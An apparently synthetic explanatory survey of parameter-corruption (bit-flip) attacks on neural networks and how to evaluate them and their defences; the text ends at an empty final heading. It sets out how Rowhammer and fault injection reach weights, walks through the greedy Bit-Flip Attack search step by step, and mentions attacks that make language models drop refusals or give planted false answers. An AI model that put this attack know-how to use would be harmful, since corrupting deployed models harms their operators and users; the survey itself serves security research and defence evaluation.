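# How to evaluate attacks and defences that alter a neural network's stored parameters, and how such evaluations go wrong

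## How stored parameters are attacked, and what a study of such an attack measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and the network then computes its output by combining them with its input. A modest image classifier such as ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights. They are stored as binary digits in a file on disk and, while the model runs, in a memory chip. A parameter-corruption attack changes some of those digits, so that the network computes a different output from the same input.

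The smallest change of this kind is a bit flip, in which one stored digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Two 2019 papers, one on floating-point weights and the other on 8-bit weights, showed that attacking a network this way is easier than many researchers had assumed. They had expected it to be hard because networks tolerate a good deal of random damage. Both results depend on how numbers are represented in memory.

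### One weight, one flip

Many deployed models are quantized, which means that they keep their weights in few bits, often as 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. An integer z then stands for the real value s × (z − z₀), where s is the scale and z₀ the zero point. Common schemes fix the zero point at 0, so that the weight is simply the scale times the integer. A whole layer, or a smaller group of weights within it, shares one scale. The eight digits encode the integer in two's complement, a convention in which the top digit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1:

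z = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight with the stored integer 5 (00000101) is worth about 0.020. Flipping the top bit changes the integer to −123 (10000101), worth about −0.484. This moves the weight by 128 times the scale, whereas flipping the bottom bit would move it by only the scale itself, which hardly matters. Whichever bit flips, the result stays between −128 and 127 times the scale, so a small weight can at worst become about as large as the largest in its layer, with the wrong sign.

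Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. The usual 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m, and the value is (−1)^sign × 1.m × 2^(e−127). *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its exponent field holds 124, or 01111100. Flipping the top bit of that field changes it to 252, and the number becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷. A flip in the middle of the fraction leaves the first five decimals of 0.15625 unchanged. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights are that small, so almost every weight in the model can be enlarged this way.

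Hong and colleagues measured how often a single flipped bit does harm in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn and tested the damaged network on the full validation set each time. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits, alone, made the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in most models the worst single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. Only flips from 0 to 1 did such damage. Testing every bit would have taken too long for the largest networks (about 942 days for one of them), so their figures are estimates from 20,000 sampled parameters, tested on a tenth of the validation images. These estimates are if anything too low, because the team flipped only the top exponent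 bit in those networks.

The nineteenth model was a copy of a small digit classifier with a different activation function, the step that each layer applies to its sums before passing them on. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which removes many of the huge negative numbers that a flip produces. The copy's function lets negative values through, and its vulnerable share was 99%, compared with 50% for the original.

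The same team converted another digit classifier to 8 bits and found no vulnerable parameters, compared with 49% before the conversion. That result comes from one small network, but a hardware experiment supports it. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, stored four larger image classifiers on a memory chip, each in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point and in 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and fired one electromagnetic pulse at the chip. The pulse changed an average of 6% to 7.5% of the chip's bits, with little difference between formats. The floating-point models lost almost all of their accuracy. In the 32-bit versions, more than 1% of the weights in a damaged block turned into the special code for "not a number", which spreads through every sum it enters. The 8-bit version of VGG-11, the largest network tested, still ranked the right label first for around 70% of the images,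 about as often as before the pulse. Using even fewer bits does not keep adding safety. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and one flip of its top bit crosses half of them. Breier and colleagues found the best trade-off at 8 bits.

Software for running "8-bit" models keeps a small part of their numbers at higher precision, such as the biases that an image network adds to its sums or the normalization weights of a language model. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in a quantized ResNet-18. The median loss of accuracy was zero for flips in the 8-bit part and 75 percentage points for flips in the high-precision part. The 8-bit part holds up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image networks they tested, which explains why random flips so rarely do damage.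 That rarity is little evidence of how much damage an attacker could do by choosing which bits to flip. A claim about an 8-bit model has to state which of its numbers the attacker could reach.

### Routes to the stored numbers

Most of this literature assumes that the attacker uses Rowhammer. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program activates the same rows often enough between two refreshes, cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster than normal and some of them flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine, as another customer of a cloud server might, and does not need physical access or permission to write to the victim's data. On most memory modules few cells can flip, and their locations and the direction in which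 they flip vary from module to module.

*DeepHammer* (2020) carried out such an attack on quantized networks in real memory and took minutes to flip the chosen chain of bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) used Rowhammer on the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors, which run much of today's AI, and reduced model accuracy by up to 80%.

The standard hardware defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual code repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. With three or more, the repair can go wrong and corrupted data can be accepted as correct. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main protection against Rowhammer on its graphics processors, and until recently the known attacks produced too few flips to get past it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced at least a hundred times more flips than the best earlier attack. With ECC switched off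 so that flips could be counted, it found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single 16-byte blocks across four models of card. With ECC switched on, the attack crashed one card about once an hour on average and also gained control of the machine. Planting a chosen error in a network is a different task, and would be hard with double and triple flips this rare, but an attacker who controls the machine can rewrite the model directly.

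Other routes require the attacker to be near the device. *DeepLaser* (2018) ranks the common techniques by precision. Disturbing the supply voltage or the clock is the least precise, electromagnetic pulses can target a region of the chip, and a laser can flip single bits. A laser can cause a fault without altering the stored copy. In the experiments of *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), the beam forced single bits to 1 while a microcontroller was reading its flash memory, and the fault lasted only for that read.

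Finally, an attacker may tamper with the model file before anyone loads it. Someone who can write to the file can change many bits as easily as a few, so the number of flips measures how well hidden the change is, not how hard it was to make. A checksum at loading time detects this tampering but not flips that happen later in memory. Many evaluations exclude file tampering. Abumandour and colleagues, for instance, assume that the victim obtained an unmodified model from a trusted source.

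### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack has the simplest goal, which is to make the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. The natural floor is random-guess accuracy, the level a model reaches without using its input. This is about 10% on ten equally common classes, 0.1% on the thousand classes of ImageNet, and 25% on a test with four possible answers.

A targeted attack tries to cause chosen errors on chosen inputs. *T-BFA* (2020) flips a small number of bits so that the model assigns images from one or more source classes to a class the attacker chooses. TA-LBF, one of three targeted attacks described in *Aegis* (2023), makes the model misclassify a single specific sample without changing that sample. A fall in overall accuracy is a drawback for such attacks because it exposes the attacker.

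The remaining goal is to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The bit flips make the model output the attacker's chosen class when an input contains a small pattern, which the attacker can add to any input. Without the pattern, the model should behave as usual. The other two attacks in *Aegis*, TBT and ProFlip, work this way. TBT flips bits only in the final layer, while ProFlip may flip bits in any layer.

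What a study has to measure depends on the attack's goal. If the goal is general damage, one accuracy figure may be enough. A study of a targeted attack has to measure at least the share of chosen inputs on which the model errs as intended and the accuracy on all other inputs. For an attack that uses a trigger, these become the success rate on inputs with the trigger pattern and the accuracy on inputs without it. Studies use the term "attack success rate" for several different quantities. In studies of targeted attacks it is often a share of inputs, but Abumandour and colleagues use it for the share of runs in which the model's accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.

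### The Bit-Flip Attack, step by step

Later studies copy, extend or defend against the second of the two 2019 papers, *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), most often. *Bit-Flip Attack* targets quantized models because floating-point models are too easy a target. Random flips achieve little against quantized models, so the attacker has to search for the right bits.

The search uses the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as a given number changes. Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, while the attacker uses it to raise the loss and treats each stored bit as a number that can be changed. From the formula for z above, the gradient for the top bit of an 8-bit weight is −128 times the scale times the gradient for the weight itself. For the next bit, the factor is 64 instead of −128.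 The highest-ranked bits are therefore mostly high bits. A bit is useful to the attacker only if flipping it moves it in the direction that raises the loss, so a 0 must have a positive gradient and a 1 must have a negative one.

The attacker holds the complete model and a small sample of data, the attack set. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Run the attack set through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every weight bit.
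2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, regardless of sign.
3. Flip that bit, run the attack set again, note the loss, and put the bit back. Do this for one layer after another.
4. Compare the losses across layers, and flip for good the bit that gave the highest.
5. Return to step 1 with the damaged network, and stop when the accuracy has reached the target or a preset number of rounds is over.

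The trial in step 3 is worth running because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, while flipping the top bit changes a weight by half the available range. The prediction can be badly wrong for such a large change, so the trial measures the effect instead. Rakin and colleagues compare the outputs with those of the undamaged model, so the attacker needs images but no correct labels. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time without looking further ahead. A later round can even reverse an earlier flip, though this rarely happened in the experiments. The search is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of flips that would do the job.

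In an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93 million weight bits, 13 targeted bit flips reduced ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to the level of random guessing. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 69.8%, which is the accuracy of the original floating-point network.) A hundred random flips in the same network lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits, 11 targeted flips were enough to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

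Later attacks have fewer requirements. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) uses neither an attack set nor a search. It picks weights by their size and flips their sign bits, and its tests cover 48 ImageNet models. Hong and colleagues had found that single sign flips did no severe damage in the small networks where they tested them, so the choice of weights seems to matter a great deal here. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip can break a large language model in either floating-point or integer format. CoarseHammer, the attack of Abumandour and colleagues, does not need the weight values and works with flips anywhere in the small high-precision parts of the model. In tests that assumed every flip lands in such a part, it reduced ten models, four of them language models, to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs. The successful runs took a median of at most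 24 flips. The search that produced the 13-flip result of 2019 is still a common baseline for evaluating new attacks and defences.

### Families of defence

One family of defences changes the number format or the network itself so that a single bit flip can do less damage. Examples include converting parameters to 8 bits and capping the values that layers pass on. In one of the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, a fixed cap cut the vulnerable share of parameters from 47% to 3% but also cut the accuracy of the undamaged model from 56.5% to 39.8%. A cap fitted to each layer avoided that loss and left about 5% of the parameters vulnerable.

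Detection methods leave the weights as they are and check for signs of change. *BARE-AI* (2026) builds performance monitors into the hardware, and *LM-Fix* (2025) combines detection with rapid recovery for language models. Error correction stores redundant information from which the system can restore the original bits. ECC does this for all data in memory, while *SANAI* (2026) does it specifically for neural networks by embedding the check bits in the weights. Randomised inference makes the path through the network unpredictable. *Aegis* attaches extra classifiers at several depths and answers each input from one of them at random, so the attacker cannot know which layers will be used.

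### Reading "N flips bring accuracy to A"

Results in this field are usually reported in the form "N flips bring accuracy to A", and a defence is reported as raising N or keeping A high. N depends on several of the experimenter's decisions as well as on the network, and the 13 flips reported by Rakin and colleagues illustrate most of them.

Thirteen flips is the median of five attacks on one trained network, each using a different random set of images. For their smaller networks the team printed all five values, and on an 8-bit ResNet-32 these were 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31. A reader who saw only the median of 12 would not know that one set of images required more than twice as many flips. The end point matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. These attacks stopped when accuracy fell below 0.2%, twice the level of random guessing. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack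 Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) found that a milder target takes far fewer flips to reach.

Changing which part of the network can be attacked can reverse a study's conclusion. When Rakin and colleagues confined the search to the first layer of a VGG-16 network on a ten-class task, 20 flips reduced accuracy to 10%, but the same number in the last layer left it at 85%. The last layer may still be a good target for other goals. In its main result, *TFL* (2026), a targeted attack on language models, alters only the last layer, with a stated cap (the attacker's budget) of 50 flips.

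Hong and colleagues express damage as a share of the original accuracy, while others use percentage points. For a model that starts at 76.1%, a "10% drop" leaves 68.5% by the first measure and 66.1% by the second. N can also mean the number of flips performed or the number of bits that differ at the end. These counts differ when the search flips a bit and later flips it back. Rakin and colleagues report both counts and found one such case, with 23 flips and 21 changed bits.

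| Choice | In the 13-flip result | A different choice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers | 32-bit floating point (Hong and colleagues) |
| What the attacker knows | Every weight | The architecture only (Abumandour and colleagues) |
| Attack set | 256 validation images | None (*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*) |
| Bits open to attack | Weights in any layer | Last layer only (*TFL*) |
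| Limit on flips | None stated with the result | At most 50 (*TFL*) |
| Placement of flips | Simulated, every flip succeeds | Real memory (*DeepHammer*) |
| End point | Accuracy below 0.2% | Loss of over a tenth of the original accuracy (Hong and colleagues) |
| Figure reported | Median of five attacks | Share of runs that reach random guessing (Abumandour and colleagues) |

Rakin and colleagues tested the damaged network on the whole validation set, including the images they had used to pick the bits. This overlap makes no practical difference with 256 of ImageNet's 50,000 images, but on a small test set it could make an attack look stronger than it is.

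## Setting the attacker's knowledge, goal and budget

The 13-flip result from 2019 applies to an attacker with full knowledge of the model and no stated limit. Before the first run, evaluators have to decide what the attacker knows and can reach, how much the attacker may change, and which outcome counts as success. Studies often leave one of these unstated, so tables of flip counts end up ranking attacks that had different aims.

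### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know a model's architecture (its layers, their shapes and their number formats), its weight values, or both, and may or may not have data to run through it. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and usually has a small sample of data. Rakin and colleagues, *SBFA* and *TFL* all assume a white-box attacker. This is realistic when the victim runs a model that anyone can download, but it is a strong assumption when the weights are private, because a program that only shares a server with the victim has no copy of them.

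In *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024) measured how much their attack, B3FA, depends on knowing all the weights. B3FA uses no data and only part of the weight bits, which the attacker has read out of memory through a hardware leak. It fills in the missing bits to make each weight as close to zero as possible, since most trained weights are small. It then looks for the filters with the largest weights relative to the filter's size and flips the sign bit of the largest weight in each. With 80% of the bits known, 20 flips reduced a MobileNetV2's accuracy from 69.8% to about 8% on a 100-class task. With 60% known, the same number of flips reduced it to about 50%.

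The gradient search of 2019 did much worse on incomplete weights. With 90% of the bits known, 100 flips lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by at most two percentage points, while B3FA lowered it by 44 points with 20 flips. The comparison was not quite even, because Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random for the gradient search but used the near-zero guess for their own attack. A random guess at an unknown top bit is wrong half the time, and each wrong guess shifts the weight by half its range, so the gradients came from a badly distorted copy of the network. Part of the difference may be due to how the bits were filled in. Either way, a white-box flip count does not apply to an attacker who lacks a tenth of the bits.

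An attack described as working "without data" or "without weights" may only be doing without the victim's. *Invisible Hands* (2025) presents an attack on language models that needs no knowledge of gradients, data or weights. As Abumandour and colleagues describe it, the attacker takes a public model with the victim's architecture, ranks its weights on public data, and flips the same positions in the victim. This requires less than having the victim's own weights, but a suitable public model has to exist.

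CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires the least knowledge. Its attacker knows the order of the model's operations and the shapes of its parameter arrays (tensors), but has no access to its weights, training data or gradients. The attack relies on earlier methods for recovering an architecture from a shared machine.

The attacker does not need to know the weights because the high-precision biases of image networks are usually 32-bit integers, and flipping bit k of such an integer changes it by 2ᵏ steps whatever its value. In six image networks, a random flip in the median bias tensor changed the final scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in the median weight tensor, measured by the expected squared change. CoarseHammer ranks 32-bit tensors by their size divided by the number of operations that read them, and starts with the lowest-ranked, which are small tensors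 that many operations share. In language models it targets the normalization weights and the attention biases.

CoarseHammer used less knowledge than the 2019 search but did not need more flips. When every intended flip succeeded, the 2019 search brought four of the networks to random guessing within 6 to 19 flips, and CoarseHammer's median successful run took 2 to 4. A white-box attacker could have made the same flips, so the result shows a weakness in the older search, not an advantage to knowing less. Anyone who calls a defence safe against white-box attackers should also test it against attacks that use less knowledge.

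| Attack | Weights needed | Data needed | Flips that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues; *DeepHammer* | All | A batch of test data | The exact bits chosen |
| B3FA (Ghavami and colleagues) | Part of the bits | None | The exact bits chosen |
| *Invisible Hands* | Those of a similar public model | Public data | The exact bits chosen |
| CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues) | None | None | Any bit in the target tensors |

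Abumandour and colleagues give a longer comparison of this sort, which sets CoarseHammer beside ten earlier attacks. Its columns cover the architecture, the weights, the test data, the need for exact bits, and whether the attack changes software that other programs share. Two of the ten alter program code rather than parameters. Among the other eight, TA-LBF makes a network misclassify one particular sample, DeepVenom plants a backdoor, and PrisonBreak makes a language model comply with harmful requests. The comparison has no column for the goal, so a reader comparing flip counts from the eleven papers would be mixing tasks of very different difficulty.

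A table of assumptions can also differ from the method it summarises. Ghavami and colleagues' table lists B3FA as needing only a partly recovered architecture, but the attack's first stage aims to recover the exact architecture. The description of the experiment is a safer source for an attack's assumptions.

### What the attacker can reach, and when

Changes to the model file and changes in running memory call for different protection. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, protect the file with ParDef, which stores the weights in an error-correcting code and decodes them once, when the model loads. Like a checksum at loading time, this does not protect against later flips in memory, which Duan and colleagues declare out of scope. *BARE-AI* instead assumes that the weights sit in main memory or on the chip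 and that faults occur while the model runs. Although both defences address bit flips, comparing their success rates would give a buyer little help in choosing between them.

A search chooses which bits to flip using the weights' current values, so its list goes out of date if the owner keeps training the model. Most evaluations avoid this by keeping the weights fixed. Abumandour and colleagues let six image networks train for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) and flipped up to four bits at the start of each. Training changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights, but four of the networks still fell to random guessing in every run. In the other two, training repaired some of the damage between flips, so ResNet-18 fell to random guessing in 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%.

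In *SBFA*, the number of bit flips an attack needs depends on which of the model's numbers the attacker can change. It ran its search on seven language models, first with only the 8-bit weights open to attack and then with the numbers kept at high precision open too. In the wider setting, one flip was enough on both tests for all seven models. In the narrower setting, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the exceptions include Gemma 3 12B, which took five flips on one test and seven on the other. Both settings are called attacks on an 8-bit model. *SBFA* considers the wider one more realistic because a deployed model contains all of these numbers. That holds as long as they are all in memory the attacker can disturb, but some accelerators keep the high-precision numbers on the chip.

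### Sparse, dense and structured changes

A budget limits how much the attacker may change, and there are several ways to measure "how much". Write δ for the list of differences between the altered weights and the original ones. Three common measures, called norms, are:

- L₀, the number of weights that changed at all;
- L₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights;
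- L∞, the largest change to any single weight.

Suppose an attacker changes one weight by 0.5. Then L₀ is 1, and both L₂ and L∞ are 0.5. If the attacker changes a million weights by 0.001 each, L₀ is a million, L₂ is 1 and L∞ is 0.001. The second attack is a million times larger than the first when measured by L₀, but 500 times smaller when measured by L∞.

Duan and colleagues call an attack sparse if its limit is on L₀, the number of parameters changed, and continuous (dense) if its limit is on L₂ or L∞. A structured attack changes groups of weights together, such as all the weights in one channel, the part of a layer that computes one of its outputs. Bit-flip attacks are sparse, though the number of flips is not exactly L₀, because two flips in one weight change only one parameter. For Rowhammer, the number of flips is the more useful limit because each flip needs its own weak memory cell.

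The changes an attack makes to the weights have to be possible with the access the attacker is assumed to have. Changing most of the weights slightly means altering millions of bits. This is easy for an attacker who can write to the model file, but no one has used Rowhammer to flip that many bits in memory with control over each one. The dense attacks in ParDef's evaluation therefore fit its assumption of file tampering, but would make little sense in a study of Rowhammer.

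Duan and colleagues fix a range of budgets for each shape: 25 to 100 flips, 1 to 7 channels, and an L∞ limit from 1/255 to 16/255. Fixing them in advance is good practice, but the last two need units. In VGG16, one of the networks they tested, a channel has 27 weights in the first layer and 4,608 in the last convolutional layer, so the size of a one-channel change depends heavily on the layer. If the dense limit applies to the plain value of each weight, its effect also depends on the layer. In the earlier example of a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, one step of the 8-bit scale is almost exactly 1/255, so the budgets allow each weight to move by 1 to 16 steps. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.05, a change of 16/255 is larger than any of the weights. Researchers who use such a limit should state whether it scales with the layer.

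Success rates under different kinds of budget are not comparable. On an unprotected ResNet-32 with ten classes, Duan and colleagues report success rates of 82% for 50 flips, 93% for five channels and 20% for dense changes of up to 8/255. These results don't show that dense changes are the least dangerous, because there is no basis for treating 8/255 as equivalent to 50 flips, and a looser limit on dense changes could have reversed the order.

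We can compare how one defence responds to each shape of attack. When Duan and colleagues removed the error-correcting code from ParDef, the success rate of the bit-flip attack rose from 22% to 69%, and that of the structured attack from 18% to 34%. Removing the step that reorders and rescales the channels had a larger effect on the structured attack, whose success rate rose to 68%, than on the bit-flip attack, whose rate rose to 40%. *Aegis* did best of all the defences against bit flips, but ParDef did best against the other two shapes, so testing a defence only against bit flips supports claims only about bit flips.

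These figures also show how a study can change an attack's goal. The bit-flip attack in this evaluation is ProFlip, the backdoor attack that *Aegis* was tested on. Duan and colleagues pick its target class at random, but they count as a success every image that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Their success rate therefore measures general damage rather than how often the model gave the class the attacker wanted.

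### The attacker without a limit

Most studies in this literature set no limit on the number of bits an attacker may flip. Hector and colleagues examined the standard setting, which later studies adopted from Rakin and colleagues. It gives the attacker complete knowledge and the goal of reducing accuracy to near random guessing (in practice, 11% on ten classes), but it rarely includes a maximum number of flips. Without one, the attacker continues until the goal is met.

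To see how this affects the result, they recorded how many flips it took to lower accuracy past each of several levels. The table shows one of their networks, the fifth of five copies of an 8-bit VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The flip counts are means of five attacks with different attack sets, and the last two columns are derived from these means.

| Accuracy falls below | Mean flips | Standard deviation | Extra flips since the previous level | Points lost per extra flip |
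|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 0 | | |
| 50% | 9 | 1.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 19.6 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| 11% | 113.2 | 51.9 | 93.6 | 0.15 |

After about 20 flips, the model misclassifies three out of four images, and hardly anyone would keep using it. The attack then uses another 94 flips, 83% of the total, to lower accuracy by the final 14 points. Most of the 113 flips that a study would report therefore come after the model is already useless. The flip count is also least stable at the end, where its standard deviation is 46% of the mean, compared with 12% at the 50% level.

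This copy is the most extreme of the five. In the other four, the last stretch took 69% to 80% of the flips, and in five copies of ResNet-20 it took about half. One likely reason for the slow finish is that the search chooses each flip by how much it raises the loss. The loss can keep growing on images that the model already gets wrong, so the chosen flips need not affect the few correct answers that remain.

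Hector and colleagues recommend that every evaluation either fix a budget or report several graded goals. With a fixed budget, the evaluator reports how much accuracy is left after, say, 20 flips. With graded goals, the evaluator reports how many flips it takes for accuracy to fall to 75%, 50% and 25%. Where there is room to print it, the whole curve of accuracy against flips shows both, and Ghavami and colleagues print such curves for up to 100 flips. In one of their cases, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its bits known to the attacker, accuracy had fallen from 76% to about 40% by the end of the curve. A study that counted an attack as successful only if it reduced the network to random guessing would have recorded this one as a failure.

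A budget should reflect what an attacker could do. Hector and colleagues point out that equipment and the risk of detection limit real fault attacks. The physical limits on flips determine the equipment limit. Published budgets often only set a point at which the program stops, which doesn't indicate what an attacker could do. Ghavami and colleagues stopped at 100 flips because the experiments were becoming slow. Abumandour and colleagues allow 32 flips in an image network and 64 in a language model, and *SBFA* allows 500 rounds of search for an attack that typically needs one flip.

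There is still a case for reporting the random-guess goal along with the others. It requires no judgement about how far accuracy must fall, whereas a level such as 25% is a choice that would differ between a hospital system and a photo album. A model with 25% accuracy on ten classes is also still well above chance, so it retains some of what it learned. Many papers since 2019 have used the random-guess goal, and a new study that omits it cannot be compared with them.

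Reducing a model to random guessing is a hard goal for an attack, so an attack that achieves it has shown a lot. The same goal is a lenient test of a defence, because a model becomes useless long before its accuracy falls that far. According to Abumandour and colleagues, *Aegis* raises the number of flips that the 2019 search needs to reach random guessing by up to 38.4 times. If most of the additional flips come after the model is already useless, its owner gains much less than that factor suggests. Only the flip counts at milder levels of damage could show whether this is the case.

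*SANAI* avoids choosing a level by comparing how many errors it takes to do the same damage with and without the defence. On a small language model without protection, 26 flips did a certain amount of damage. With protection, and with the layout of the code public, an attacker needed about 600 errors to match it, or 23 times as many. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it holds only for the amount of damage chosen as the reference.

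### When the criterion changes the ranking

The choice of goal can alter which network or attack looks best. Averaged over the five copies of each network that Hector and colleagues trained, VGG-11 takes 3.8 times as many flips as ResNet-20 to reach 11% accuracy. The ratio falls to 1.8 at 25%, 1.5 at 50% and 1.2 at 75%. Nearly all of VGG-11's apparent advantage in robustness comes from the number of flips each network needs to lose its last few correct answers.

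Abumandour and colleagues found an outright reversal between attacks when they compared CoarseHammer with the 2019 search, *DeepHammer* and B3FA. They tested six networks on four simulated grades of memory, from modules with very few weak cells to more vulnerable ones, with 400 simulated modules in each of the 24 settings. When success meant reducing a network to random guessing, CoarseHammer succeeded more often than the other three attacks in all 24 settings. In the least vulnerable memory, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while the others never succeeded.

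They then counted a run as a success if the model lost 10% of its original accuracy. By this criterion, *DeepHammer* beat CoarseHammer in four of the 24 settings, and B3FA beat it in one. CoarseHammer still led in at least 19, so the general conclusion holds, though not "in every setting".

The way the attacks work suggests why. *DeepHammer* searches among the bits that the given memory can flip, and in the two least vulnerable grades it landed more flips than CoarseHammer on every network. Each of its flips does limited harm, but many together can reduce a model's accuracy by a tenth while leaving it far better than random guessing. CoarseHammer lands fewer flips, but in places where a single one can ruin the model. The strict criterion favours rare, severe damage, and the mild one favours frequent, slight damage. An operator who would notice a collapse within minutes but could miss a slow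 loss of quality has reason to care more about the mild criterion.

### What random guessing means on a real test sample

Abumandour and colleagues define random-guess accuracy as the score from always choosing the most common class. They do so because a ruined network often outputs the same class for every input, and it gets this score if that class is the most common one. They test each image network on 1,000 randomly drawn examples, and for CIFAR-10 the most common class makes up 11.2% of the sample. Random-guess accuracy is therefore 11.2%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. It is 9.6% on their speech task and 50% on a task with two equally common classes.

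The difference is small but can decide whether a run counts as a success. Under the 11% threshold that Rakin and colleagues used, a run that left the network always predicting the most common class in this sample would not count, even though the network would be completely broken. A threshold of exactly 10% would be worse. A program that picks one of ten classes at random for each of 1,000 images scores 10% on average, with a standard deviation of about one point, so it would score above the threshold almost half the time.

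Small test samples make this uncertainty larger. *SBFA* scores its damaged models on 100 questions and counts an attack as successful if accuracy on four-way questions falls below 25%. The standard deviation of a pure guesser's score is 4.3 points, and a damaged model whose true accuracy was 30% would score below 25% about one time in nine. This hardly affects the headline results, most of which are at or near zero. It has more effect on the number of single bits that each push a model below the threshold, which *SBFA* also uses to compare models. That number may include some flips that did moderate damage, after which the model scored below 25% by chance.

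### Criteria for language models

Equally damaged language models can score 25% in one study and 0% in another, depending on how answers are scored. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has four possible answers per question. In *SANAI*'s experiments, unprotected models fall to about 25% on it, the level expected by chance. In *SBFA*'s, most fall to 0%. *SBFA* accepts an answer only if the model's output exactly matches the reference, so a model that produces garbled text scores zero. If the test made the model choose among the four options, the same model would get about a quarter of the questions right by chance.

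A score of 0% is therefore not a more complete failure of knowledge than 25%. *SBFA* also reports 0% for most models on SST-2, where the model labels a film review as positive or negative. If a model gave the wrong label every time, one could reverse its answers and have a perfect classifier, so a score of zero indicates that the model no longer produces either label.

The same flips can look much less severe on another test. *SBFA* chose flips using MMLU and measured their effect on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79% to 32%, and Qwen3-8B from 83% to 41%. Both scores are above chance, so neither attack succeeded under the random-guess criterion, although the same flips gave 0% on SST-2 and on a set of arithmetic problems. The software that *SBFA* used for ARC-Easy normally compares the probabilities the model assigns to the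 answers, without asking it to write anything. This would explain the difference if the models kept some of their knowledge but lost the ability to express it. A report should state how answers were scored and what score a model that ignores the question would get.

Perplexity measures damage without any questions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) of a sample text:

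perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

In *AttentionBreaker*, three bit flips in an 8-bit Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters reduced MMLU accuracy from 67% to 0% and raised perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000. A perplexity of 12.6 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Chance-level perplexity is therefore the size of the vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, so the damaged model predicted text worse than one that considered every token equally likely.

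*SilentStriker* (2025) counts that same rise as a weakness of the attack, because users notice gibberish at once. Its attack aims to lower accuracy without raising perplexity much, so that the model writes fluent but wrong answers. Because high perplexity is a success for one attack and a failure for the other, the two can't be ranked on a single metric.

An attacker may aim to use up the operator's computing time rather than to change the model's accuracy or fluency. *BitHydra* (2025) tries to make a model write for as long as possible. With one to four bit flips, the output for more than 90% of prompts reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) has a similar aim and defines "infinite generation" as using up the allowed number of tokens. Such results depend on the limit, since a model that would have stopped at 3,000 tokens counts as endless under a limit of 2,048.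 An evaluation should also check the quality of the text, because a model broken in some cruder way may also fail to stop.

The comparison in *TFL* has several of these problems. *TFL* makes a language model give chosen false answers to two questions, about the first American president and the highest mountain. It lists its results beside those of four other attacks and marks each of the four as having failed to produce a targeted attack, though none was designed to produce one. PrisonBreak, for example, aims to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and the comparison does not measure refusals.

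The flip counts are also hard to compare. *TFL* reports 3 to 14 flips for its own attack and 50 for three others, but 50 is the fixed budget those three were run with, not the number they needed. One of them, the search from *AttentionBreaker*, collapsed a closely related model with three flips. The number formats also differ in the floating-point results, which use 4-bit for the three other attacks and 16-bit for *TFL*.

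Even within *TFL*, the number of flips depends on what the attacker wants the model to answer. Making Qwen3-8B give the wrong but plausible answers William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo took 4 flips. Making it answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32, and its accuracy on unrelated arithmetic problems was 60% afterwards instead of 81%.

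## Checking which changes real hardware allows

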